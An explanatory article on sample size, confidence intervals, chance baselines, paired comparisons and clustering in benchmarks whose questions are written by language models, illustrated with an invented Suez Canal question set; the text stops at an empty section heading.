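# Sample size and statistical reliability in evaluations made of model-generated questions

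## What an accuracy figure on generated questions estimates

Developers find out what a language model knows largely by asking it a fixed set of questions and counting the correct answers. Such a test is called an evaluation, or a benchmark if many groups reuse it. For years people wrote the questions, but now a language model often writes them, usually along with the answers that will count as correct. The result is a single accuracy figure, such as 71% on 3,000 questions. This figure directly measures only how well the tested model did on those questions. How well it reflects the model's knowledge of the subject depends on where the questions came from.

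### History and present use

Researchers have worked on automatic question generation for more than two decades, according to *ActuBench* (2026), which describes a system for generating actuarial problems. They first used rules and templates, and later neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and questions. Models that follow instructions made questions easier to draft. When Elkins and colleagues showed teachers a set of questions from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, most needed minor edits or none.

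Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write 154 datasets that test how other models behave. Crowdworkers who rated the examples found them highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. These ratings apply to individual questions, so a dataset can have every label correct and still cover its subject unevenly.

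Benchmarks now commonly include model-generated questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% took at least some of their items from a language model. It also found that 47.5% generated synthetic examples to increase their size, a figure that presumably includes examples from templates and ordinary programs. The review stops at articles from 2024, so both shares may well be higher today. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

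### How a generated question becomes a score

Question generation starts with a prompt, the written instruction to the model that will write the questions (the question-writer). The prompt names a topic or includes a document, and it specifies the format. Long documents are usually split before they go into the prompt. The pipeline in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) cuts each document into chunks so that the questions are spread across the whole text.

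In an invented example, the document is an encyclopedia article on the Suez Canal, and the prompt asks for one multiple-choice question with four options. The question-writer returns the question "In which year did the canal open?", the options 1859, 1869, 1914 and 1956, and an answer key (the answer recorded as correct) of 1869. The wrong options are all real dates from canal history (digging at Suez began in 1859, the Panama Canal opened in 1914, and Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956), so a model that has learned the subject imperfectly could choose any of them.

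Next comes filtering. The invented question has a flaw, because someone who hasn't seen the article can't tell which canal it means. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, give real cases of the same fault. Their system rewrote "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" so that the question named the programming language and the operation, and it threw out a question about the date on which someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation. The Suez question would come back as:

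> In which year did the Suez Canal open to shipping? (A) 1859 (B) 1869 (C) 1914 (D) 1956

Benchmarks differ in who filters the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all the questions in AA-Omniscience. *ActuBench* uses a separate verifier to check its questions, and *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put its generated questions through at least three rounds of expert review.

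A filter can also select for difficulty. Jackson and colleagues tried every question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set challenging. Such a rule would probably remove the Suez question, even though nothing is wrong with it, because most models know the date. A model's accuracy on the filtered set therefore depends partly on how hard the designers chose to make the set.

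The surviving questions go to the tested model, the one whose answers are scored. It receives the question and the options but not the article. If it picks B, it gets 1 for this question, and otherwise 0. Free-text answers are harder to compare with the key, so another language model, the judge, determines whether they match. Accuracy is the average of the ones and zeros. A model that picks at random would still get about 25% on four-option questions, which is the chance level.

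### Sample, population and error

The 3,000 questions are a sample from a larger population of possible questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistics on the assumption that an evaluation's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen super-population, and that the evaluator wants to know the model's average score over all of it. This population is mostly a useful fiction for a human-written exam, but it is closer to real for generated questions, because anyone with the prompt, the question-writer and the filter can generate more of them.

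A second run would produce different questions, and the tested model would score a little higher or lower on them. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target caused by this random sampling, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, usually at the 95% level. For a score of 71% on 3,000 independent questions, the 95% interval runs from about 69.4% to 72.6%. The 95% means that if an evaluator generated and scored a hundred sets of questions in the same way and computed an interval from each, about 95 of the intervals would contain the target.

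Many models also sample their answers, choosing words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller therefore splits the variance of a score into a part due to the evaluator's draw of questions and a part due to randomness in the model's answers.

Variance is the scatter of results across repetitions, and bias is the distance between the average of all those repetitions and the target. Suppose a question-writer produces many more questions about dates than a historian would ask, and the tested model is unusually good at dates. Every set from this question-writer will then overstate the model's accuracy by about the same amount. Using ten times as many questions would reduce the scatter but not the bias. The ordinary standard error and confidence interval measure only scatter, so a heavily biased figure can have a very narrow interval.

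Bias also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If that is the model's accuracy on this question-writer's questions, the surplus of dates is not a bias, because it is typical of those questions.

### Three targets for the same figure

An accuracy of 71% can serve as an estimate of any of these:

- **accuracy on this set**: how the tested model does on exactly these 3,000 questions;
- **accuracy on this writer's questions**: how it would do on everything that this question-writer would produce from this prompt and that would survive this filter;
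- **accuracy on the subject**: how it would do on questions about the history of canals in general, whoever wrote them.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

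An accuracy figure on questions written by a language model is most naturally read as an estimate of accuracy on more questions generated the same way. Estimating accuracy on the subject itself requires first defining what the subject includes. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) asks experts to specify who would use the model, what ability is being tested, and what each test item must contain. The paper tries this with social workers in US schools who use chatbots to prepare for meetings with teachers. Six of the social workers compared test prompts from a model given the full specification with prompts from a model given a two-sentence overview and some examples, and they consistently found the former more realistic. The study is small, but it illustrates that changing the instructions can change the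 kind of items a model generates, even when the subject stays the same.

"Accuracy on the subject" can be too vague to have a value, because nobody has a list of every fair question about canals from which to draw at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling from a defined task space even in part. An evaluator can make the target definite, for instance by adopting an exam syllabus or by averaging over many acceptable question-writers. Readers who hear that a model "scores 71% on canal history" will assume some such target whether or not anyone has defined it.

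### Generating the set again

A thought experiment separates the three. An evaluator throws away the 3,000 questions and has the same question-writer, A, produce a new set from the same prompt, and then another. After that the evaluator gives the prompt to a different question-writer, B. The tested model stays the same throughout. All the numbers here are invented:

| Question set | Accuracy of the tested model |
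|---|---|
| Writer A, original set | 71.0% |
| Writer A, second set | 70.2% |
| Writer A, third set | 71.6% |
| Writer B, first set | 64.3% |
| Writer B, second set | 65.1% |

Only the top row matters for accuracy on the original set. The model answered 71.0% of those questions correctly, and results on later sets cannot change that figure.

The top three rows all estimate the same quantity, accuracy on writer A's questions. They differ by about as much as we would expect from sampling, and the interval from the original set, 69.4% to 72.6%, contains both later results.

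For accuracy on the subject, the table is bad news. The two question-writers disagree by about six points, and the interval from the original set misses both of B's results. There is no mistake in the calculation. It allowed for a fresh draw of questions from A, and what changed was the question-writer. Nor does anything inside A's sets reveal the gap, because they agree so well with one another. B may be closer to the truth, or A may be, or both may be off in the same direction. (How far real question-writers differ is something that only measurement can settle.)

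Something like the regeneration step has happened in practice, though with a different filter and the same question-writer. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops "saturated" questions that had become too easy to distinguish current models. Most models score lower on it than on the original, which the firm attributes to the change in the dataset and not to any decline in the models.

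The firm also compares scores on its public questions with scores on its private ones. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.991, and the average difference is 0.2 points. This is reassuring about accuracy on this writer's questions, but less so than it looks, because Jackson and colleagues chose the public tenth of the original release so that results on it would match the full set. The comparison provides no evidence about accuracy on another writer's questions, since the same writer produced both the public and the private sets.

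### How many questions are enough

This is the question evaluators most often ask, and it has no answer until they name the target.

If the goal is to measure accuracy on this particular set of generated questions, the evaluation already includes every question, and adding more would only change what is being measured. Some uncertainty remains because the model's answers vary from run to run. Asking the same questions several times and averaging the results reduces it.

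If they want accuracy on this writer's questions, the number does matter, and one can calculate how many independent questions a given precision requires.

More questions from the same question-writer soon stop improving an estimate of accuracy on the subject. In the invented example, 30,000 questions from A would narrow the interval to about half a point on either side, but the accuracy figure would still differ from B's by about six points. An evaluator with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on more question-writers, prompts and source documents.

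A set of generated questions can rank models correctly even when the scores themselves are wrong. If A's questions are too easy by the same amount for every tested model, subtracting one score from another cancels the error. The error does not cancel when the questions suit one model more than the others, which may happen if that model wrote them.

AA-Omniscience illustrates which target a published uncertainty refers to. The benchmark is in current use, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on whether models can predict their own performance, includes the 6,000 questions as one of its tasks. Jackson and colleagues computed each score from a single pass through the questions. They justify this with ten repetitions for a sample of models, in which the standard deviation of the main index (correct answers minus incorrect ones, on a scale from −100 to 100) stayed below 0.005. This figure probably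 refers to the index before multiplication by 100, which makes the limit half a point on the published scale. It can hardly be in published points, since changing a single answer from correct to "don't know" moves the published index by 0.017.

Either way, the ten repetitions used the same questions, so the figure measures how stable accuracy is on this set. It doesn't include the variation that would come from having GPT-5 write a new set of questions or having a different model write them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on GPT-5 as a limitation and suggest that a future version could use several models to write the questions.

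Artificial Analysis lists the three highest accuracies on version 1.1 as 68%, 67% and 66%. The first two are from the same model, Claude Fable 5.1, at different settings. Artificial Analysis gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures, so a reader can't tell whether the order would stay the same on a new set of questions from the same question-writer.

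## How many independent questions separate a score from chance

The 95% interval around a score of 71% on 3,000 questions, from 69.4% to 72.6%, comes from a short formula. If a tested model answers n independent questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Each question is scored one or zero, so its score has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the expected score. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. For a score of 71% on 3,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 3,000), or 0.83 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 1.6 points either way.

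The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so an evaluator who doesn't yet know the score can plan for that as the worst case:

| Independent questions | 95% margin at 50% accuracy | 95% margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 300 | ±5.7 | ±3.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 | ±1.1 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |
| 30,000 | ±0.6 | ±0.3 |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. At 50% accuracy, going from 1,000 questions to 3,000 cuts the margin by 1.3 percentage points, and going from 3,000 to 10,000 cuts it by only another 0.8.

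The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions drawn from one article on the Suez Canal aren't ten separate pieces of evidence, so the formula gives too small a standard error for them. The calculations below don't correct for this.

### Scatter from the questions and scatter from the answers

The formula lumps together the two kinds of randomness that Miller separates. He gives each question i its own expected score, xᵢ. For right-or-wrong scoring this is the probability that the tested model gets the question right, which may be 0.98 for one question and 0.3 for another. If the model answers every question K times and the evaluator averages the results, the variance of the accuracy is

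Var = (Var(x) + σ²/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and σ² is the average variance of a single answer to a fixed question. Repeating the questions shrinks only the σ² term.

Miller works through a case in which the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and σ² is 1/6, which add up to 1/4, the variance of a single answer's score for a model that gets 50% right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On 3,000 questions, the margin would fall from 1.8 points to 1.3 with four answers per question, and it would never go below 1.0.

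Spreading the same 12,000 answers over 12,000 different questions would reduce the margin to 0.9 points. When new questions are easy to produce, adding them is usually better than repeating old ones. The exception is when an evaluator wants to know accuracy on this set only. Var(x) then drops out, and in Miller's case the margin falls from 1.5 points with one answer per question to 0.7 with four.

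Repeats also help less when the model is more consistent. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, asked several models each exam question five times. Claude 3.5 was usually right on all five attempts or wrong on all five, and was more consistent than GPT-4o. For a perfectly consistent model, σ² is zero and repeats add nothing.

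One of the two mistakes Miller warns against is counting repeated answers as extra questions. In the example above, ten answers to each of 3,000 questions give a margin of 1.1 points, but someone who counts them as 30,000 independent results would report 0.6. The correct procedure is to average the answers to each question, then compute the standard error across those averages.

The other mistake is to turn down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to stop its answers varying. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true/false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 40% chance always gets it wrong. Probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 all become 0 or 1, and Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The expected score can change too. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, expected accuracy rises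 from 67% to 75%, though the model is no more capable than before. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR 2026 conference, lists hardware among the sources of randomness.

If a model answers without writing out its reasoning, the evaluator can remove σ² entirely by scoring each question with the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer.

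### Small sets and extreme scores

The factor of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. The curve fits poorly when there are few questions or when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

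Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, measured how badly this goes wrong. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 evaluations for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often various intervals contained the true value. The ordinary interval fell well short of its stated level on the smaller sets. So did the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results. Two alternatives did well even there:

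- **The Wilson interval** contains every candidate accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. The standard error comes from the candidate and not from the observed score, so it doesn't vanish at 100%.
- **The Bayesian interval** starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. After S right answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

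For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval is nearly the same. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues reran it with mismatched assumptions, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of the ordinary interval.

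The choice between the Wilson interval and the ordinary one matters little for an overall score on 3,000 questions. For the score of 71%, the two differ by about 0.03 points at each end. The choice matters more when the evaluator breaks the result down by topic. Suppose the questions cover 60 topics with 50 questions each, and a model gets 48 right on one topic. The ordinary interval runs from 90.6% to an impossible 101.4%, and the Wilson interval from 86.5% to 98.9%. As a rule of thumb, the ordinary interval extends above 100% when there are fewer than four wrong answers, and below zero when there are fewer than four right ones. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so evaluators have little reason not to use it everywhere.

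### What chance means exactly

The chance level is the mean of 1/(number of options) over all questions. It is 25% if every question has four options, but it can differ if the number of options varies, even when the average is four. For example, if half the questions have two options and half have six, a guesser gets 50% on the first half and 16.7% on the second, or 33.3% overall.

The exam questions that Gabay and colleagues used had varying numbers of options, with a chance level of 28%. On the multiple-choice questions, a small model called Mathstral scored 22% and Llama 3 8B scored 31%, and neither result was significantly above guessing. This is unsurprising because the whole test sample was 200 questions. Even if all had been multiple choice, a guesser would have scored between about 22% and 34% in 95% of repetitions.

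Free-text questions have a chance level close to zero, because there is nothing to pick from.

To compare tests with different chance levels, evaluators often rescale the score so that guessing becomes 0 and perfection stays at 1:

rescaled score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the chance level. One way to read this is to imagine that the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy would then be k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula. A score of 71% with four options becomes 61%. With two options it becomes 42%. Real models often have partial knowledge and can rule out an option or two, so k is a convenient summary and shouldn't be taken literally as the share of facts that the model knows.

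Rescaling also divides the standard error by (1 − c), which multiplies it by 1.33 for four options and by 2 for two options. The margin of 1.6 points on the raw score becomes 2.2 or 3.2 points. The distance from chance grows by the same factor, so rescaling doesn't change the score's statistical significance. But publishing the rescaled score with the raw margin overstates its precision.

### How many questions it takes to beat chance

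A test against chance can wrongly credit a pure guesser with knowledge, or fail to detect knowledge that a model has. Researchers usually limit the probability of the first error to 5%, counting deviations in both directions, and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting a real advantage of a given size.

Suppose the questions have four options and the tested model's true accuracy is 30%, five points above chance. With n questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), so the observed score must exceed 25% by 1.96 of these to count as significant. The model's own score scatters around 30% with a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / n). To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the model's true accuracy must lie 0.84 of its own standard errors above it. Both distances have to fit inside the five-point gap, which gives

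n = (1.96 × √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − c)²

or about 610 questions. At that size the threshold is 28.4%. The same formula gives the rest of this table:

| True advantage over chance | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 160 | 90 |
| 5 points | 780 | 610 | 320 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 3,740 | 1,860 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 14,800 | 7,250 |

More answer options make it easier to distinguish a score from chance, because a guesser's score varies less around 10% (ten options) than around 50% (two options). A set of 3,000 four-option questions can reliably detect an advantage of about 2.2 points over chance.

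This is far more than the invented canal benchmark needs. Ten questions would usually be enough to show that a model with a true accuracy of 71% beats chance. Six or more right answers would be significant, since a guesser gets that many only 2% of the time, and the model would get them 87% of the time. So "significantly better than chance" is a very weak claim about a model that scores 71%. Thousands of questions are only necessary when the model barely beats chance, as can happen with a small model or a set designed to be too hard for current models.

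The accuracy of the chance rate, c, also matters most in these cases. If a model with no knowledge of the subject can score 28% on a four-option test, then a large enough set of questions will almost certainly show that such models "beat chance" when c is set at 25%, and adding questions will only make this false result look more convincing.

### Why the real floor can be higher

The simplest way to beat 25% without knowledge is to exploit the position of the answer. Suppose the question-writer puts the right answer at B in 40% of its questions. A uniform guesser still gets 25%, but a model that always picks B gets 40%, and one that always picks A gets less than 25% if fewer than a quarter of the right answers are at A. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) took each model's most probable letter as its answer and found that 17 models,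 65% of those tested, responded mostly or only with A. Such a model's score depends on where the right answers are placed, not on what it knows about the subject. If a program shuffles the options of every question at random, any fixed preference for a letter earns 25% on average.

Shuffling can't remove cues in the wording of the options. A question-writer may write a careful, qualified right answer and three short wrong ones. If the right answer is the longest option in 45% of the questions, then always picking the longest option scores 45%. The score of this rule varies from set to set. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) tried it on its benchmarks and found that it did about as well as guessing. An evaluator can compute the rule's score on a new set in a minute.

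Some cues involve the options as a group. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question that asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly picked the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy stopped working.

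A question-blind baseline measures all such cues at once. It is the accuracy of a method that sees the options but never the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on three established benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most frequent letter. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the right and wrong answers differ in style as a result. In the 2025 study, all 12 newer models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on grade-school science questions.

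A question-writer that generates the whole question, right answer included, avoids the mismatch of authors. But this doesn't seem to be enough. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options only, and tested it on questions that it hadn't seen in training:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the options | Chance | Accuracy from options only |
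|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | People | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | People, with extra wrong options from GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% |
| YourBench copy of MMLU | A language model, which also wrote the questions | not given | 61% |

These are only three benchmarks, and they differ in more than authorship, but the highest figure belongs to the fully generated set, the kind at issue here. The classifier also had an advantage over an ordinary tested model because it could learn each benchmark's quirks from training examples. Without that training, the same small model still got 23% on MMLU-Pro, more than twice the chance level.

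A model that can answer a question directly does not need such cues. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to detect models that rely on them even when shown the question, and found no sign of this in the 12 models they tested.

Nor is every success without the question a cheap trick. Given only the years 1859, 1869, 1914 and 1956, someone who knows the history well might realise that the question is about canals, and even that it is probably about the opening of Suez. That takes real knowledge of the subject. In the 2025 study, the models often tried to reconstruct the missing question, and when they did so and got the answer right, the reconstruction matched the original in 83% of cases on the science questions. (The evidence is the models' own written reasoning, which passed several checks but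 may not reflect how they reached their answers.)

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. Three strong models try to answer from the options alone, then guess the question. The check flags an item only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. With GPT-5 judging whether the questions match, the check agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, so it is more useful for estimating how common shortcuts are than for rejecting individual questions.

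I would therefore not subtract the question-blind score from a strong model's accuracy and treat the difference as its knowledge. For a weak model scoring near the floor, though, the question-blind score is a much better baseline than 1/(number of options).

Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, used 3,842 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Nearly all have four options and 20 have three, so the chance level is 25.04%. Mantha's question-blind baseline ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often a correct answer in the training data. It scored 28.09%, more than four standard errors above chance. It works because 64.5% of the training questions share their answer with at least one other question. Generated questions could easily have the same weakness if the model writing them keeps using the same famous names and dates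 as answers.

The simplest systems that Mantha trained scored about 33%, which is eight points above chance but only five above the question-blind baseline. Mantha also ran a control that paired each question with another question's options. A system that relies on the options alone would keep its advantage. Mantha's systems fell to chance, which is good evidence that they were using the questions.

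Even a perfectly clean set of questions has a higher floor if the evaluator makes many attempts and reports the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the expected accuracy of the best of t guessers is

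(1/n) × Σ k × (F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ)

summed over k from 0 to n. With 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts per task on six language models and 16 tasks. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it failed to beat the best of the same number of guessers.

Large question sets mostly solve this problem. On 3,000 four-option questions, the best of ten guessers scores only about 26.2% on average. But adding questions doesn't reduce the risk of a false positive, because the score needed for significance also moves closer to chance. If 20 models guess independently on such a test, the probability that at least one scores significantly above chance is about 40%.

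### Comparing two models

Most readers mainly want to compare one model with another. If they have only the two accuracies and their standard errors, they can calculate the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Suppose model A scores 71% and model B scores 69% on the same 3,000 questions. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 2.3 points, so the two-point lead isn't significant.

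This wastes information, because both models faced the same questions. Some sets contain more hard questions than others by luck, and this pulls both scores down together. Pairing removes the shared luck: the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each question, giving 1, 0 or −1, and computes the standard error of these differences. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong contribute to the difference between the scores. If A alone is right on 9% of the questions and B alone on 7%, the variance of the differences is 0.09 + 0.07 − 0.02², or about 0.16, and the margin is 1.4 points. The lead of two points is now significant, with no new data. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

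Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that developers publish the paired differences and their standard errors. Outsiders usually can't calculate these because they would need the result for every question, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores.

To plan a comparison in advance, he gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a true difference δ:

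n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

For a 5% test with 80% power, the first bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², about 7.85. Each σ² term is one model's answer variance divided by the number of answers per question. The remaining term, ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), is the variance of the difference in expected scores. It is small when the same questions are hard for both models.

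In Miller's worked example, the answer variances are zero and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. He concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. But 1/9 doesn't follow from his assumptions. He assumes that the two models' expected scores each have a variance of 1/12 and that their correlation is 0.5, so their covariance is 1/24. That makes ω² equal to 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 questions. The paper has only one listed version, from November 2024, so no later version corrects the figure.

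The slip overstates the requirement, but the example as a whole is optimistic because it assumes zero answer variance, which is realistic only when the evaluator can read the answer probabilities directly. If each model instead gives one sampled answer per question, and Miller's other assumptions hold, each σ² is 1/6 and the requirement rises to about 3,630 questions. Sampling ten answers per question would lower it to about 1,020.

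For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per question, the large bracket in the formula is almost exactly d, the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong, so n is about 7.85 × d / δ². If d is 16%, showing a two-point difference reliably takes about 3,100 questions, and showing a one-point difference takes about 12,600. Most generated evaluations contain a few thousand questions, so a ranking in which neighbouring models are one point apart would need sets several times larger.

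## Why generated questions count for fewer than their number

The margins of error calculated so far assume the questions are independent, and generated questions rarely are. If ten of them come from one article on the Suez Canal, a model that knows the canal's history will probably get most of them right, and one that doesn't will miss most of them. After seeing five answers, an observer could guess fairly well whether the other five would be right, so those five add little information.

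Statisticians call a group of questions with a common origin a cluster. In generated sets the origin is often a document, because pipelines usually take several questions from each one. Questions on the same topic also form a cluster. For example, 50 questions about 19th-century canals all draw on much the same reading. Questions made from one template are more closely related, because every version of "In which year did the ___ Canal open?" tests the same kind of recall. Paraphrases are closer still, since two wordings of one question have the same answer.

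The model that writes the questions also tends to repeat itself. When a prompt asks for a batch of twenty, having the earlier questions in context helps the model avoid exact repeats, but the twenty may still share a style and difficulty. When each question comes from a separate call, the model doesn't have the earlier ones in context, and a hundred requests for a question about the Suez Canal may well produce dozens about its opening date. A filter that deletes identical wordings will miss many near-copies.

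This matters when estimating the tested model's accuracy on the writer's questions in general, rather than on this set alone, because a new set would come from new documents, and the model knows some documents better than others.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, scores on two questions from the same document are no more alike than scores on any other two. If ρ is 1, the tested model gets either all of a document's questions right or none of them.

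For right-or-wrong scores, the total variance is p(1 − p), so the model's underlying accuracy varies from document to document with a standard deviation of √(ρp(1 − p)). With an overall accuracy of 71% and a ρ of 0.1, that is 14 percentage points. The model would get about 85% on a document one standard deviation easier than average and about 57% on a document one standard deviation harder.

ρ is also the correlation between the scores of two questions from the same cluster, which makes it possible to correct the standard error. The total score on a cluster of m questions has a variance of p(1 − p) for each question, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Clusters are independent of one another, so for n questions in clusters of equal size

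Var = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect. Dividing n by this effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise estimate. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

In a hypothetical example, 3,000 questions come from 300 articles, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, the effective sample size is about 1,580, and the margin of error on a score of 71% grows from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to prompts that try to provoke harmful answers, because these often come from relatively few templates. With 25 prompts per template and the same ρ, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

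Kaur also warns that the effective sample size is an approximation based on variances. It works for ordinary margins of error but not in formulas that need a whole number of independent trials. For those cases, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of success vary between clusters.

### The limit on what more questions can add

With G clusters of m questions each, the effective sample size is Gm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Dividing the top and bottom by m gives

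n_eff = G / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

As m grows, the term (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero, and the effective sample size rises towards G/ρ. It never goes above that. For 100 documents the formula gives:

| Questions per document | Total questions | Effective size, ρ = 0.05 | Effective size, ρ = 0.2 | Effective size, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 690 | 357 | 122 |
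| 30 | 3,000 | 1,224 | 441 | 124 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 | 481 | 125 |
| No limit | No limit | 2,000 | 500 | 125 |

At a ρ of 0.2, going from 10 questions per document to 100 makes the set ten times as large but the effective sample only 35% larger. Doubling the number of documents always doubles the effective sample.

If documents are free, the most precise set for a given number of questions has one question per document. If a new document costs k times as much as a new question, for example because someone has to find and check it, the most precise set for a given budget has about √(k(1 − ρ)/ρ) questions per document. For k = 10 and ρ = 0.2, that is about six.

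### Computing a clustered standard error

An evaluator who has the scores doesn't need to estimate ρ at all. The clustered standard error, which Miller takes over from the social sciences, comes directly from the results:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (score − overall accuracy))² )

To compute the clustered standard error, the evaluator subtracts the overall accuracy from every score, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If the questions are independent, the positive and negative differences within a cluster mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If scores in the same cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, the totals are larger and so is the standard error.

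Here is a tiny invented case. Four articles supply five questions each, and a model gets 5, 5, 3 and 1 of them right, or 70% overall. At 70% the expected number per article is 3.5, so the totals are 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5. Their squares add up to 11, and √11 / 20 gives a standard error of 16.6 points. The ordinary formula gives 10.2. (Four clusters are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real estimate.)

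To compare two models, the evaluator runs the same calculation on the differences between their scores on each question. Clustering often reduces the effective sample size less in this case, because subtracting the scores removes the part of an article's difficulty that both models share.

### How strong the clustering is in practice

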